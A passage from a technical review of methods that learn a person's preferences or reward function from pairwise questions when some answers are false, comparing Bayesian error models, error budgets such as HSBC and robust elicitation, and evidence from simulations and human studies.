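A second repair makes the estimate less eager to fit every answer. In *Eliciting Consumer Preferences Using Robust Adaptive Choice Questionnaires* (2008), Abernethy, Evgeniou and colleagues let zᵢ be the features of the product that the person chose in question i minus those of the product they rejected. They estimate the partworths w by minimising

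Σᵢ (1 − w · zᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is small when each chosen product scores about one unit more than the rejected one. The second term, called a regulariser, penalises large partworths, and λ sets how strongly. If someone gives opposite answers to the same question, the answers cancel out and the estimated difference between the products is zero. The formula is equivalent to combining a normal prior with a normal error model, so it is a Bayesian method, although Abernethy and colleagues derive it from statistical learning theory. They show that the original polyhedral estimate is a limiting case of the same general scheme as the regulariser's weight goes to zero.

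For the next question, the method considers pairs that the current estimate rates as tied. Among those, it picks the direction in which the sum above is flattest, where the answers so far constrain w least. The strength λ must be set before there are any answers to tune it on, and Abernethy and colleagues use 1/n after n questions.

In a first simulation with 500 people, the regularised method's error kept falling through all sixteen questions, while the polyhedral method's error stopped falling after a few. In the main simulations, regularised questions did significantly better than polyhedral ones in 10 of 12 comparisons and worse in one. Under hierarchical Bayes, their advantage averaged 11.9% with noisy respondents and 2.9% with accurate ones, as one would expect if the advantage comes from robustness to false answers. Regularised questions beat both non-adaptive designs in only three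 of the six comparisons with noisy respondents.

Abernethy and colleagues then asked 500 people about digital cameras, randomly assigning 125 to each of four kinds of questionnaire. The regularised questions gave the best predictions on 8 of 12 measures. They were never significantly worse than any rival, and were significantly better than each rival on at least one measure. This is better evidence than the wine study offers, because some respondents answered the original polyhedral questions and the assignment was random. But the regularised and polyhedral methods differ in more than their treatment of error. The squared term also has a weakness, which is that the largest mistakes affect the estimate most. If the true gap between two products is 3 units, a false answer adds (1 + 3)² = 16 to the sum at the true partworths, whereas a false answer to a tied question adds only 1.

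*Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, by Sauré and Vielma (2019), stays closer to Bayes' rule. The learner starts with a normal distribution over the partworths, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, so its region of likely values is an ellipsoid. Updating on an answer under the Bradley-Terry model gives a distribution that is no longer normal, so after each answer the method replaces it with the normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance. The probability of an answer depends only on the reward gap w · ψ between the two options, which has mean m = μ · ψ and variance σ² = ψᵀΣψ under the learner's current distribution. The calculation is therefore fast, because it requires only one-dimensional integrals, however many features there are.

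The same two numbers determine how useful a question is. In one approximation that Sauré and Vielma derive, an answer divides the determinant of Σ, which is proportional to the squared volume of the ellipsoid, by

1 + σ² / (2 + 2 cosh m)

A question with an expected gap of m = 0 and an uncertainty of σ = 2 halves the determinant. With the same σ but an expected gap of 3, a question reduces it by only 15%. The best questions have an expected gap of zero and a large σ. Choosing one took less than a third of a second on average.

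Sauré and Vielma simulated 100 people in each of four conditions and applied the same Bayesian estimator to the answers each method collected. After sixteen questions, the ellipsoidal method had 15% to 21% less error than the polyhedral method with an error model. Adding the error model to the polyhedral method made little difference. For noisy respondents, it lowered the error from 0.97 to 0.94 when tastes varied and raised it from 0.80 to 0.81 when tastes were similar.

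The simulated people in these tests chose according to exactly the model that the ellipsoidal method assumes. Sauré and Vielma did test a wrong prior, centred away from the population's real average. Under hierarchical Bayes, the ellipsoidal questions gave a larger error than the polyhedral questions with an error model after eight questions (0.82 against 0.73), but a smaller error after sixteen (0.56 against 0.65). More answers can correct a wrong prior, but they can't be relied on to correct a wrong likelihood, because the learner uses the likelihood to interpret every answer.

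### The likelihood principle

Adaptive questions also worry statisticians because a false answer can influence the next question, which makes the questions depend on the errors. This problem is known as endogeneity, and sampling experiments had found that it biases estimates of partworths. Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, respond with the likelihood principle, which holds that the likelihood function contains all the relevant information in the data about the parameters. Bayesian analysis follows this principle automatically, and they argue that an analyst who follows it can ignore the endogeneity when estimating, once the data are collected.

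Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, extend the argument to choices between options. Let xₖ be the kth question and aₖ the answer to it. For a person with weights w, the probability of the whole record is the product, over all questions, of

Q(xₖ | earlier questions and answers) × P(aₖ | xₖ, w)

Q is the rule that picks the questions. The learner cannot see w, so it picks each question from the record alone, and Q has the same value for every hypothesis. Q therefore cancels when Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In the one-weight example with an assumed error rate of 10%, the learner asks about 0.722 after a yes at 0.5, whether the true weight is 0.3 or 0.9, so its choice of question gives no information about the weight beyond what the passenger's yes already gave.

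The cancellation requires the analyst to use every answer that influenced later questions. Danaf and colleagues simulated 10,000 travellers who each chose from sixteen menus of transport plans. The first two menus were random, and a recommender system built the others from the traveller's earlier choices. With all sixteen menus, the estimated average value of access to public transport was 0.985, close to the true 1.000. With only the third menu, the estimate was 1.911, because that menu depended on each traveller's first two choices and the likelihood no longer included them. With all fourteen later menus it was 1.001, though some other parameters were still off. The problem arises when the analyst pools many people to estimate what the population wants. It would also arise if an analyst pooled raters and deleted false-looking answers that had already influenced later questions.

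The argument is valid, but it only justifies removing Q from the formula. The remaining factors, P(aₖ | xₖ, w), still have to be right. Danaf and colleagues say they assume a correctly specified model of behaviour, and they mention that such models usually omit learning and fatigue.

The example of the passenger with the faulty display satisfies every other condition: the first question did not depend on any answer, the learner used all the answers, and Q cancels. The learner still settled near 0.45, although random questions with the same wrong likelihood would have led it to 0.6. An analyst can thus ignore how the questions were chosen if the likelihood is right, but with a wrong likelihood that choice can determine whether the learner finds the truth.

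### What theory guarantees under noise

Given the right kind of error, there are proofs that Bayesian questioning works. Nowak's analysis of generalised binary search includes a version with soft updates. Suppose the learner has N candidate weights and assumes an error rate of ε, and let r be the highest real error rate on any question. For a single unknown weight, the chance that the learner's favourite is wrong after n questions is at most N(1 − c)ⁿ, where

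c = ¼ [1 − ε(1 − r)/(1 − ε) − r(1 − ε)/ε]

With 1,000 candidates, r = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, c is 0.1, and the chance of a wrong result is below 1% after 110 questions. Ten questions would be enough if every answer were true. By this bound, noise makes the search about eleven times as long, but the number of questions still grows only with the logarithm of N.

The proof requires a known limit on the error rate, a limit below one half, and errors that are independent from one answer to the next. Knowing the limit is the least demanding of these requirements. If r reaches ε, c falls to zero and the bound no longer guarantees anything, but the designer can leave a margin by assuming a higher rate. Toubia and colleagues set α′ for the wine study from a pretest with 66 people. In their simulations, the exact value of α′ hardly affected accuracy unless it was close to 1 or to 0.3, which is nearly random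 guessing among four products.

The limit of one half is more of a problem, because r is the error rate on the worst question and near-ties are almost coin flips. Suppose the 1,000 candidates are 0.001 apart and the passenger follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 10. A threshold halfway between two neighbouring candidates gives a reward gap of 0.0005 and an error rate of 49.9%. The bound is then about 15 million questions. Even for ten candidates spaced 0.1 apart, it is about 900. A learner may need far fewer in practice, and confusing two weights that differ by 0.001 does little harm, but the guarantee is no longer useful for designing a questionnaire of ordinary length.

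*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) compares a greedy learner with the best possible strategy for choosing questions. It shows that splitting the hypotheses as evenly as possible works well without noise but can perform very poorly when answers are noisy. The learner may waste questions working out which answers were false when that makes no difference to its decision.

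Their algorithm, called EC², starts from every possible pattern of answers to all the available questions. It groups together the patterns that would lead to the same decision, and draws a link between any two patterns in different groups. The strength of a link is the product of the two patterns' probabilities. Each real answer rules out some patterns and removes their links, and the learner asks the question that it expects to remove the most link strength. When no links remain, no further answer could change the decision. Golovin, Krause and Ray prove that the expected cost is at most

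2 ln(1/p) + 1

times that of the best strategy, where p is the probability of the least likely pattern.

The strength of this guarantee depends on how many patterns of answers are possible. If any of the N yes-or-no answers can be false, all 2ᴺ patterns can occur, and the least likely has a probability of at most 1/2ᴺ. The bound is then at least 1.39N + 1 times the optimum, which a learner could satisfy by asking all N questions. The bound becomes informative when false answers are few. For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely weights, 1,000 available questions and at most two false answers, and that all combinations of weights and false answers are equally likely. There are then about 500 million combinations, and the bound is about 41 times the optimum.

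### When the person repeats the same mistake

The usual defence against random errors is to repeat the question, and Frazier and colleagues rely on it. If errors are independent and occur 10% of the time, the majority of three answers is wrong 2.8% of the time, the majority of five 0.9% and the majority of nine 0.09%.

Repetition does not help against a persistent error, where the person makes the same mistake each time. Someone who has misread the labels on two trips will probably misread them again, and someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it to be consistent. If all repetitions get the same answer, the majority answer is wrong 10% of the time however many times the learner asks.

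The repetitions also make the learner overconfident. With an assumed error rate of 10%, five identical answers change the odds between two weights by a factor of 9⁵, or 59,049. If the last four repeat the first, the five together justify a factor of only 9. If the first answer was false, it then takes five true answers instead of one, all to other questions that separate the two weights, to get back to even odds.

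A better likelihood can fix the overconfidence by counting repeated answers to the same question as one answer. New information then has to come from different questions, which helps if the mistake affects only one of them. A passenger who says no at 0.5 because of a misprint in that pair of trips will answer correctly at 0.49 and 0.51. Asking different questions doesn't help if the same mistake affects neighbouring ones. The passenger who wants to seem in a hurry answers falsely at every threshold between 0.6 and 0.7, so asking about 0.64 after 0.65 only collects another false answer.

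Bayesian theory can handle errors like these. In the setting of Golovin, Krause and Ray, each question has one fixed answer, so repeating it gains nothing, and their proof allows the errors on different questions to be correlated. But the learner must be given the joint distribution of the answers. For twenty yes-or-no questions, that means a probability for each of 1,048,576 patterns of answers, under every reward function in the hypothesis space. Assuming that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate replaces all of those probabilities with a single number. A designer who drops the independence assumption needs some other source of knowledge about which mistakes occur together.

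## The view that the damage from false answers should be capped in advance

A designer who cannot say which mistakes occur together may still be willing to assume an error budget, which is a limit, set in advance, on the number of false answers or the total size of the errors. The learner keeps every reward function that could be the true one if the budget holds, and removes the rest. Like a constant error rate, the budget is a single number, but it does not require the errors to be independent. They can be random, biased or malicious, and the learner still keeps the true reward function as long as they stay within the limit.

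### Counting votes in a batch

Xie and colleagues add a budget to hard cuts in Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting (HSBC), which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. The learner collects answers in batches of N and counts how many of them each reward function agrees with. If θ stands for the parameters of a reward function, the count is

V(θ) = Σⱼ H(fⱼ(θ))

where fⱼ(θ) is the reward that θ gives to the option the person chose in question j, minus the reward it gives to the other option. H is 1 if this difference is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative. Xie and colleagues call V a voting function, because each answer gives one vote to every reward function that agrees with it.

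An ordinary hard cut keeps only the reward functions with all N votes, so every answer has a veto. HSBC lowers the bar. The designer chooses a conservativeness level γ, the largest share of answers in a batch that might be false, and the learner keeps every θ with

V(θ) ≥ ⌊(1 − γ)N⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With N = 10, a reward function needs eight votes to survive if γ = 0.2, and seven if γ = 0.25.

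The first lemma shows that if γ = 0, one false answer in any batch permanently removes the true reward function. The second shows that if γ is above 0 and no batch has more false answers than the rule allows, the true reward function survives every batch. This holds because the true reward function gets a vote from every true answer, and a batch within the limit contains at least ⌊(1 − γ)N⌋ true answers.

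The budget has to cover several answers at once, because with N = 1, any γ above 0 lowers the threshold to zero votes and the learner never removes anything.

In the smallest example that Xie and colleagues give, a batch has three answers, one of them is false, and γ = 1/3, so a reward function needs two votes. The learner might ask the passenger from the earlier examples, whose true weight is 0.6, whether the weight is above 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. The passenger truthfully says yes to 0.3 and no to 0.8, but falsely says no to 0.5.

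| Range of weights | Yes at 0.3 | No at 0.5 (false) | No at 0.8 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.3–0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5–0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8–1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Hard cuts keep only the weights from 0.3 to 0.5 and lose the true weight. If a weight needs only two votes to stay, the learner keeps everything from 0 to 0.8, including the true weight. The learner never has to work out which answer was false, an advantage that Xie and colleagues stress. But it has learned little, since the remaining range is 0.8 wide, and hard cuts with three true answers would have left a range 0.3 wide.

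### From a line to a neural network

For a single weight, the program can list the surviving ranges. But the reward functions in HSBC are neural networks, and nobody can write down the region of parameters that survives. Xie and colleagues therefore represent it with sixteen sampled networks. They replace the yes-or-no votes with a smooth approximation so that an optimiser can push each network towards the surviving region, then discard the networks that fail the exact vote count. They replace the discarded networks with copies of some of the survivors, adding a little noise. The lemmas apply to the whole region, but the program has only sixteen points in it.

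The sixteen networks are also used to choose the questions. If n₊ of them prefer one option and n₋ the other, the pair scores 4n₊n₋/16², which is 1 for an even split and 0 if they all agree. The learner asks only about pairs that score above 0.75, so at least five networks must prefer each option.

Xie and colleagues prove a bound on the number of questions for the case where every answer is true. Suppose the learned reward may mispredict at most a share e of comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of questions is then at most proportional to

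ζ × (d log ζ + log(log(1/e) / δ)) × log(1/e)

Here d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the reward model is. The disagreement coefficient ζ measures how many comparisons remain in dispute among reward functions that are already close to the true one. If ζ is moderate, the number of questions needed grows with log(1/e), whereas with random questions it is roughly proportional to d/e.

This bound is of little use for assessing HSBC as Xie and colleagues ran it. The proof holds only for batches whose size is at least proportional to d, which generally rises with the number of weights in the network, but they used batches of ten answers with networks of more than 130,000 weights. They give no corresponding bound for γ above 0, and only suggest that a higher γ will require more questions because each batch removes less.

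### Six simulated robot tasks

Xie and colleagues tested HSBC on six simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, making a two-legged figure walk, getting a humanoid to stand up, turning a cube in a robot hand, turning a model bunny in a robot hand, and raising a four-legged robot onto its back feet. In place of a human, a program ranked pairs of motions by a hidden reward function, and the researchers flipped a share of its answers at random in every batch. They set γ equal to that share and ran each test five times.

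The table gives the average score under the hidden reward for three of the tasks. The number after each task is the score when the robot's planner is given the hidden reward.

| Task | Method | 0% false | 10% false | 20% false | 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (148.6) | Baseline | 143.3 | 101.4 | 52.3 | 42.8 |
| Cartpole (148.6) | HSBC | 137.8 | 137.0 | 130.7 | 111.3 |
| Walker (472.9) | Baseline | 444.4 | 421.2 | 401.8 | 277.0 |
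| Walker (472.9) | HSBC | 459.4 | 441.4 | 447.1 | 417.2 |
| Humanoid (210.1) | Baseline | 107.0 | 85.6 | 84.2 | 69.3 |
| Humanoid (210.1) | HSBC | 134.7 | 148.0 | 117.9 | 106.5 |

When all the answers were true, the two methods scored similarly on Cartpole and Walker. At 30% false answers, the baseline kept 30% of its error-free score on Cartpole and 62% on Walker, while HSBC kept 81% and 91%. These gaps are much larger than the variation between runs. The Humanoid results are noisier, and HSBC scored higher on that task with 10% false answers than with none, presumably by chance. On the other three tasks, which Xie and colleagues ran with 0% and 20% false answers, HSBC scored higher than the baseline at both levels.

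The size of HSBC's advantage depends on the baseline, which follows the reward-learning part of PEBBLE. The baseline fits three networks to all the answers so far with the Bradley-Terry model. It plans motions and collects answers the same way HSBC does, but HSBC uses sixteen networks. More importantly, the simulated human erred just as often on obvious questions as on hard ones, so the Bradley-Terry model was the wrong error model for this test. A Bayesian would want HSBC compared with a learner that assumes a constant error rate, which is the correct likelihood for random flips.

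Xie and colleagues describe earlier Bayesian methods, including those of Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues and of Bıyık and Sadigh, as "highly vulnerable" to false answers. Their lemma for γ = 0 shows this vulnerability for hard cuts, but the earlier methods use soft updates. The project page names two more baselines, PREF-BI and Disagreement Learning, but only for tests without false answers. Neither the preprint's appendices nor the project page compares HSBC with a Bayesian active learner when some answers are false.

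An experiment on the Walker task gives cleaner evidence for the budget, because it compares HSBC with itself at different settings. Xie and colleagues fixed the share of false answers at 20% and tried γ = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Performance dropped sharply with γ = 0 but changed little with γ = 0.3, which is above the real rate. In this task, a designer could therefore overestimate the error rate somewhat without losing much performance. Changing the batch size to 5, 15 or 20 also had little effect.

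### When a batch goes over budget

The guarantee fails if any batch exceeds its limit on false answers, and random errors are spread unevenly across batches. Suppose the person errs independently on 20% of questions and the designer sets γ = 0.2 with N = 10. A batch contains two false answers on average, but it contains three or more 32% of the time. The exact truth then survives ten batches with probability 0.678¹⁰, or about 2%. Raising γ to 0.4 allows four false answers per batch and raises this probability to about 72%.

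The one-weight example shows the drawback of the higher γ. Suppose the learner spreads ten thresholds evenly over the remaining range, dividing it into eleven gaps. If the budget allows k false answers and the person gives no more than that, the weights the learner keeps span at most 2k + 1 of these gaps. For example, when every answer is true, a weight separated from the true weight by more than k thresholds contradicts more than k answers, so the learner removes it. The table applies this bound to a search that has to narrow the range to one thousandth of its original width, again with independent errors on 20% of questions.

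| γ | False answers allowed per batch | Largest share of range left | Batches that suffice | Truth survives ten batches | Truth survives the whole search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9% | 3 | practically never | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 45% | 9 | 2% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 64% | 16 | 28% | 13% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 82% | 35 | 72% | 31% |

A larger budget makes each batch less likely to exceed the budget, but it also requires more batches, each of which could exceed it. At γ = 0.5 the method stops working because the surviving weights can span all eleven gaps.

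Larger batches make overruns rarer, since the share of false answers varies less in a large sample. With γ = 0.3, a single batch of 100 answers stays within budget 99.4% of the time, while ten batches of ten all stay within budget only 28% of the time. But with a single batch, the learner has to choose all 100 questions before it uses any of the answers. If it spreads them evenly, it may be left with 60% of the original range, compared with about 1% for ten batches of ten.

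By this arithmetic, HSBC should have ruled out the true reward function early in the runs with 20% false answers, yet it did well. Most likely, no batch exceeded its limit on false answers. Xie and colleagues say they flipped a random selection of labels in each batch, and if they always flipped two out of ten, every batch met its limit exactly. Alternatively, some batches may have exceeded the limit with little harm. When the true reward function falls one vote short, a very similar one may have enough votes because it agrees with one of the false answers, and a robot that follows it would behave almost identically. Such a function exists if the false answer was on a near-tie.

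For independent errors, though, the vote count contains more information than HSBC uses. A Bayesian who assumes a constant error rate ε gives a reward function a likelihood of

(1 − ε)^(votes) × ε^(answers it contradicts)

and so counts the same votes, but adds them up over all batches and never applies a bar. Take two reward functions and ten batches of ten answers. One gets all ten votes in nine batches and seven in the other, for a total of 97. Its rival gets eight votes in every batch, for a total of 80. With γ = 0.2, HSBC deletes the first and keeps the rival. With an error rate of 20%, each extra vote is worth a factor of 4, so the Bayesian favours the first by 4¹⁷, or about 17 billion, to one.

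The case for a budget therefore depends on errors that are not independent, which the experiments did not include. Xie and colleagues call the method "error agnostic" in their conference slides, and this is accurate as long as the number of false answers stays within the budget. It is less helpful when the share of false answers depends on the questions.

The hurried passenger has a true weight of 0.6 but answers as if it were 0.7. Only 10% of the passenger's answers to random questions are false, so a budget of 20% seems more than enough. Suppose the learner spaces ten thresholds evenly over the remaining range.

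| Batch | Range at the start | False answers | Range left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1 | 1 | 0.455–0.909 |
| 2 | 0.455–0.909 | 2 | 0.579–0.785 |
| 3 | 0.579–0.785 | 5 | 0.654–0.748 |

The third batch removes the true weight. The passenger's habit doesn't change, but as the range narrows, more of the thresholds fall between 0.6 and 0.7, where the passenger answers falsely. A larger γ only delays the removal, because a weight of 0.7 is consistent with every answer, so no batch removes it.

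If the passenger could give only two false answers per batch, the budget would work. Of the five thresholds in the third batch that lie between 0.6 and 0.7, two would get false answers and three would get true ones. The true weight would have eight votes and survive, while 0.7 would have seven and drop out. A designer who sets γ is therefore assuming a limit on false answers in every batch, including the late ones, where the questions are hardest and any bias near the truth does the most damage.

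### A budget for the size of the errors

HSBC counts a false answer as one lost vote, whether the options were nearly tied or one was far better. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, instead limit the total size of the errors. They wanted to help public agencies with decisions such as how to allocate scarce housing to homeless people in Los Angeles. An official might answer about ten questions comparing policies that differ in ten or twenty attributes, and the program then recommends one policy.

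Let ψₖ be the features of the option that the person chose in question k, minus those of the option they rejected. A hard cut would require w · ψₖ ≥ 0. Vayanos and colleagues require only

w · ψₖ ≥ −εₖ, with every εₖ ≥ 0 and Σ εₖ ≤ Γ

where εₖ is the amount by which the answer may contradict the weights and Γ is the budget for all the questions together. The person can also say that the options are equally good, in which case the gap in reward between them may be at most εₖ in either direction. The learner keeps every set of weights for which some division of Γ among the questions satisfies all the constraints. The surviving weights form a single polyhedron, so the method avoids the doubling number of polyhedra in the error model of Toubia and colleagues.

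In the one-weight example, the gap in reward at threshold t is w − t. Suppose the budget Γ is 0.2 and the passenger, whose true weight is 0.6, falsely says no at 0.5. The learner keeps every weight up to 0.7, so it keeps the true weight, which uses only 0.1 of the budget. If the true weight were 0.95, it would require 0.45, and the learner would remove it. The lasting error would then be at least 0.25, which is still substantial, though less than the 0.45 that a hard cut would cause.

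Vayanos and colleagues deliberately permit a false answer only when the person's preference between the options is slight, because they consider larger errors too unlikely to allow for. They consider an earlier method by Bertsimas and O'Hair, which instead limits the number of wrong answers, too conservative. The model by Vayanos and colleagues suits near-ties but not slips, since someone who presses the wrong key can contradict a strong preference.

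To set Γ, a designer can assume that the person's feelings about each option fluctuate randomly with a standard deviation of σ. For K questions, Vayanos and colleagues then recommend

Γ = 2σ√K × erf⁻¹(2p − 1)

where p is the desired probability that the errors stay within the budget and erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, a standard function related to the normal distribution. With σ = 0.1, K = 10 and p = 0.9, this gives a budget of about 0.57. A probability model has returned at this point, but only to set the limit. Γ grows with the square root of the number of questions because independent fluctuations partly cancel out.

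The other half of the method is how it picks questions. The goal is a good recommendation, so the learner does not try to shrink the set of weights for its own sake. It picks the question that achieves

max over questions, min over answers, max over options, min over weights of w · φ(option)

For each option, the learner finds the worst score the option could get under any weights not yet ruled out. It would recommend the option whose worst score is highest, and that score is its guarantee. To choose a question, it calculates the guarantee that would follow each possible answer, then asks the question whose lowest guarantee is highest.

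For example, suppose a taxi service offers three trips. A fast trip scores w, a roomy trip scores 1 − w, and a compromise scores 0.4 for every passenger. Before the service asks any questions, w could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the fast and roomy trips could each score 0. The service therefore recommends the compromise, which guarantees 0.4. If it trusts the answers completely, asking whether w is at least 0.5 raises the guarantee to 0.5, because the fast trip scores at least that much after a yes, and the roomy trip does after a no.

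With Γ = 0.2, a yes at 0.5 only shows that w is at least 0.3. The fast trip might score as little as 0.3, so the service still recommends the compromise. No single question would improve the guarantee if the passenger gave the least helpful answer. The passenger would have to say yes at 0.5 three times before the service recommended the fast trip. The three answers share one budget, so each has only a third of it, and w must be at least 0.43.

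Vayanos and colleagues also offer a less cautious rule, which minimises the largest possible regret. Regret is the difference between the recommended option's score and that of the best option in hindsight. After a single yes with Γ = 0.2, the fast trip could fall short of the roomy one by at most 0.4, if w is 0.3. The compromise could fall short of the fast trip by 0.6, if w is 1. This rule therefore recommends the fast trip, using the same budget and surviving weights as the more cautious rule.

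### Choosing rules for hospital beds

In simulations, Vayanos and colleagues found that their method gave better worst-case recommendations than earlier ones. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues tested it with people and reported the results in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023). They recruited 250 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and had 193 participants left after discarding repeat attempts, nonsensical replies and suspiciously fast ones.

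The participants imagined that they worked in a hospital in May 2020 and were helping to decide which COVID-19 patients would get a critical care bed. Johnston and colleagues had used British data to simulate 25 policies for prioritizing patients, and described each by 16 features, such as the years of life saved and the chance of survival in each of six age groups. Every participant answered ten questions picked by the robust method and ten random ones, in an order that varied between participants. Between the two sets they solved three short puzzles, intended to clear the first set from their minds. The program worked out the best policy according to each set of answers, and in the last question the participant chose between the two.

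The robust method is deterministic, so the researchers could compute every question in advance. With three possible answers to each question, they had to prepare for 29,523 sequences of up to nine answers. People therefore never had to wait for a question, and they could not tell from its speed which method had chosen it.

At the end, 38 people were indifferent, in some cases because both questionnaires had led to the same policy. Of the other 155, 94 (61%) preferred the policy from the robust questions and 61 (39%) preferred the one from the random questions, a split that would be unlikely by chance (p < 0.01). Johnston and colleagues report this as a 21% advantage, which is the difference of 33 people divided by 155. It does not measure how much more people valued the recommended policy or how much more accurate the estimated weights were.

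The experiment is good evidence for the robust method of choosing questions, because each participant compared the results of both methods directly. It doesn't show whether the budget helps, because both sets of answers went through the same robust recommendation step with the same Γ, and no group had a learner without a budget or with a Bayesian error model. The researchers also didn't know the participants' true weights, so they could not tell how many answers were false or whether the errors stayed within the budget. The guaranteed score was higher with robust questions, averaging 0.60 against 0.52 with the other method, but the robust method chooses its questions to maximise this score.

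### What the two budgets cost

The two budgets fail on different errors. The table assumes ten answers, with limits of two false answers for the vote count and 0.2 for the total size.

| False answers | Number (limit 2) | Total size (limit 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Four near-ties, each off by 0.01 | 4, truth removed | 0.04, truth kept |
| One slip on an easy question, off by 0.35 | 1, truth kept | 0.35, truth removed |
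| Five answers from a steady bias, off by 0.05 on average | 5, truth removed | 0.25, truth removed |

Designers who expect people to press wrong keys should cap the number of errors. If they expect hard choices, they should cap the size of the errors instead. A cap on the number fits good questions poorly in one respect, because good questions tend to offer nearly tied options. When the options are so close that the person is guessing, a batch of ten answers exceeds a budget of four errors 62% of the time, though each overrun does little damage.

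The vote count requires extra questions. Xie and colleagues used 50 batches on Cartpole when all the answers were true and 80 when 20% were false. They used 80 and 120 on Walker, and 100 and 150 on Humanoid. Each batch had ten answers, so Walker with false answers took 1,200 answers. A person would need 60 to 100 minutes to give that many, at the three to five seconds per question that Christiano and colleagues measured.

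The main drawback of a limit on total size is caution. Johnston and colleagues set σ to 0.1, slightly more than Vayanos and colleagues had used, because they could not check the value with real people and preferred to err on the safe side. This gives the budget of 0.57 for ten questions. On the scale of the passenger example, ten true answers could then narrow the range only to 0.23, even if all ten thresholds were right next to the true weight, whereas hard cuts would narrow it to about 0.001. A range of 0.23 may be enough to choose among 25 policies, but it would be little use to someone who wanted to know the weight itself.

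A short questionnaire offers some protection against systematic errors. Suppose every question falls between 0.6 and 0.7, where the hurried passenger is off by 0.05 on average. After ten questions the errors add up to 0.5, which is within the budget of 0.57. But the errors grow in proportion to the number of questions, while the budget grows only with the square root of that number. By the fourteenth question the errors total 0.70 against a budget of 0.68. One person who answers hundreds of questions with the same bias will exceed any budget of this kind, which is a reason to limit the number of unreliable people instead of the number of unreliable answers. Theorists also use a fixed total of corruption to bound the regret that false feedback can cause, and they too must assume that the total is small compared with the number of questions.

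Both methods can sometimes detect that the limit was too low, because no reward function may be left. Suppose the passenger with a true weight of 0.95, who falsely said no at 0.5, later truthfully says yes at 0.75. Reconciling the two answers requires an error of at least 0.25, so with Γ = 0.2 no weight fits, and the designer knows that the answers contain more error than the budget allowed. The hurried passenger's answers never reveal this, because a weight of 0.7 fits all of them without using any of the budget.

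## The view that the answers themselves should be made more reliable

Error models and budgets limit the damage that false answers do. A designer can also try to reduce the number of false answers by changing the questions, screening the answers, or choosing who gives them. A learner that assumes an error rate of 10% needs about 2.7 true answers to offset each false one, so preventing a false answer saves the questions needed to get them.

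### Hard comparisons get less reliable answers

As the learner's estimate improves, more of the questions it chooses are near-ties for the person, who then has trouble choosing.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how unreliable such choices are by asking people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The researchers designed three of these pairs to have an obvious answer and three to divide opinion.

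In their summary, Boerstler and colleagues say that people departed from their own usual choice about 10–18% of the time on the contested pairs. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) repeats this range. The figures for individual pairs are somewhat lower, at 12–14% in the larger study (52 people analysed) and 5–10% in the smaller one (19 people). On the obvious pairs, the rate was 1% or less in both studies.

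Haste does not seem to explain the difference. In the larger study, answers that went against a person's usual choice took longer than the others (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair, for example), and when a pop-up asked people to confirm each choice, they went back less than 2% of the time. How similarly a person rated the two patients was a better predictor of inconsistency. Boerstler and colleagues estimated these ratings by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers. On the contested pairs, the gap between the two ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with consistency.

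A departure from a person's usual choice is only a rough measure of a false answer. It can count a true answer as false when someone has changed their mind between sessions, and it misses a mistake that someone makes every time. Some people do seem to have changed their minds. Linear models fitted to different sessions of the same person agreed on 83% of all possible pairs, compared with 89% for a simulated person who followed one fixed rule.

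The distinction affects how much a designer can gain by choosing questions well. In simulations by Keswani and colleagues, Bayesian active learning kept its advantage over random questions when people misjudged the gap between two options, but lost most of it when the weights varied from one question to the next.

### Questions that are easy for the person

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues argue that information gain already accounts for how hard a question is to answer, because it equals the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's expected uncertainty when answering.

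A good question is one whose answer the learner can't predict but the person can give confidently. Volume removal doesn't subtract the person's uncertainty, so it can score a question highly just because the person would be guessing.

Suppose the household robot has narrowed its owner's preferred speed down to 3 or 7 metres per second, both equally likely. The owner's reward falls by 1 for each metre per second away from the preferred speed, and the owner answers according to the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1. The table shows scores for three questions, with uncertainty in bits.

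| Question | Volume removal | Learner's uncertainty | Person's expected uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1? | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 2 or 8? | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.130 | 0.870 |
| 1 or 5? | 0.26 | 0.825 | 0.565 | 0.260 |

Volume removal rates the first two questions as equally good. But the owner would answer the first falsely 45% of the time and the second only 1.8% of the time, so the second carries over 100 times as much information as the first. Volume removal also ranks the third question last, although it carries about 36 times as much information as the first. An owner who prefers 3 would find 1 and 5 equally good, but one who prefers 7 would almost always choose 5.

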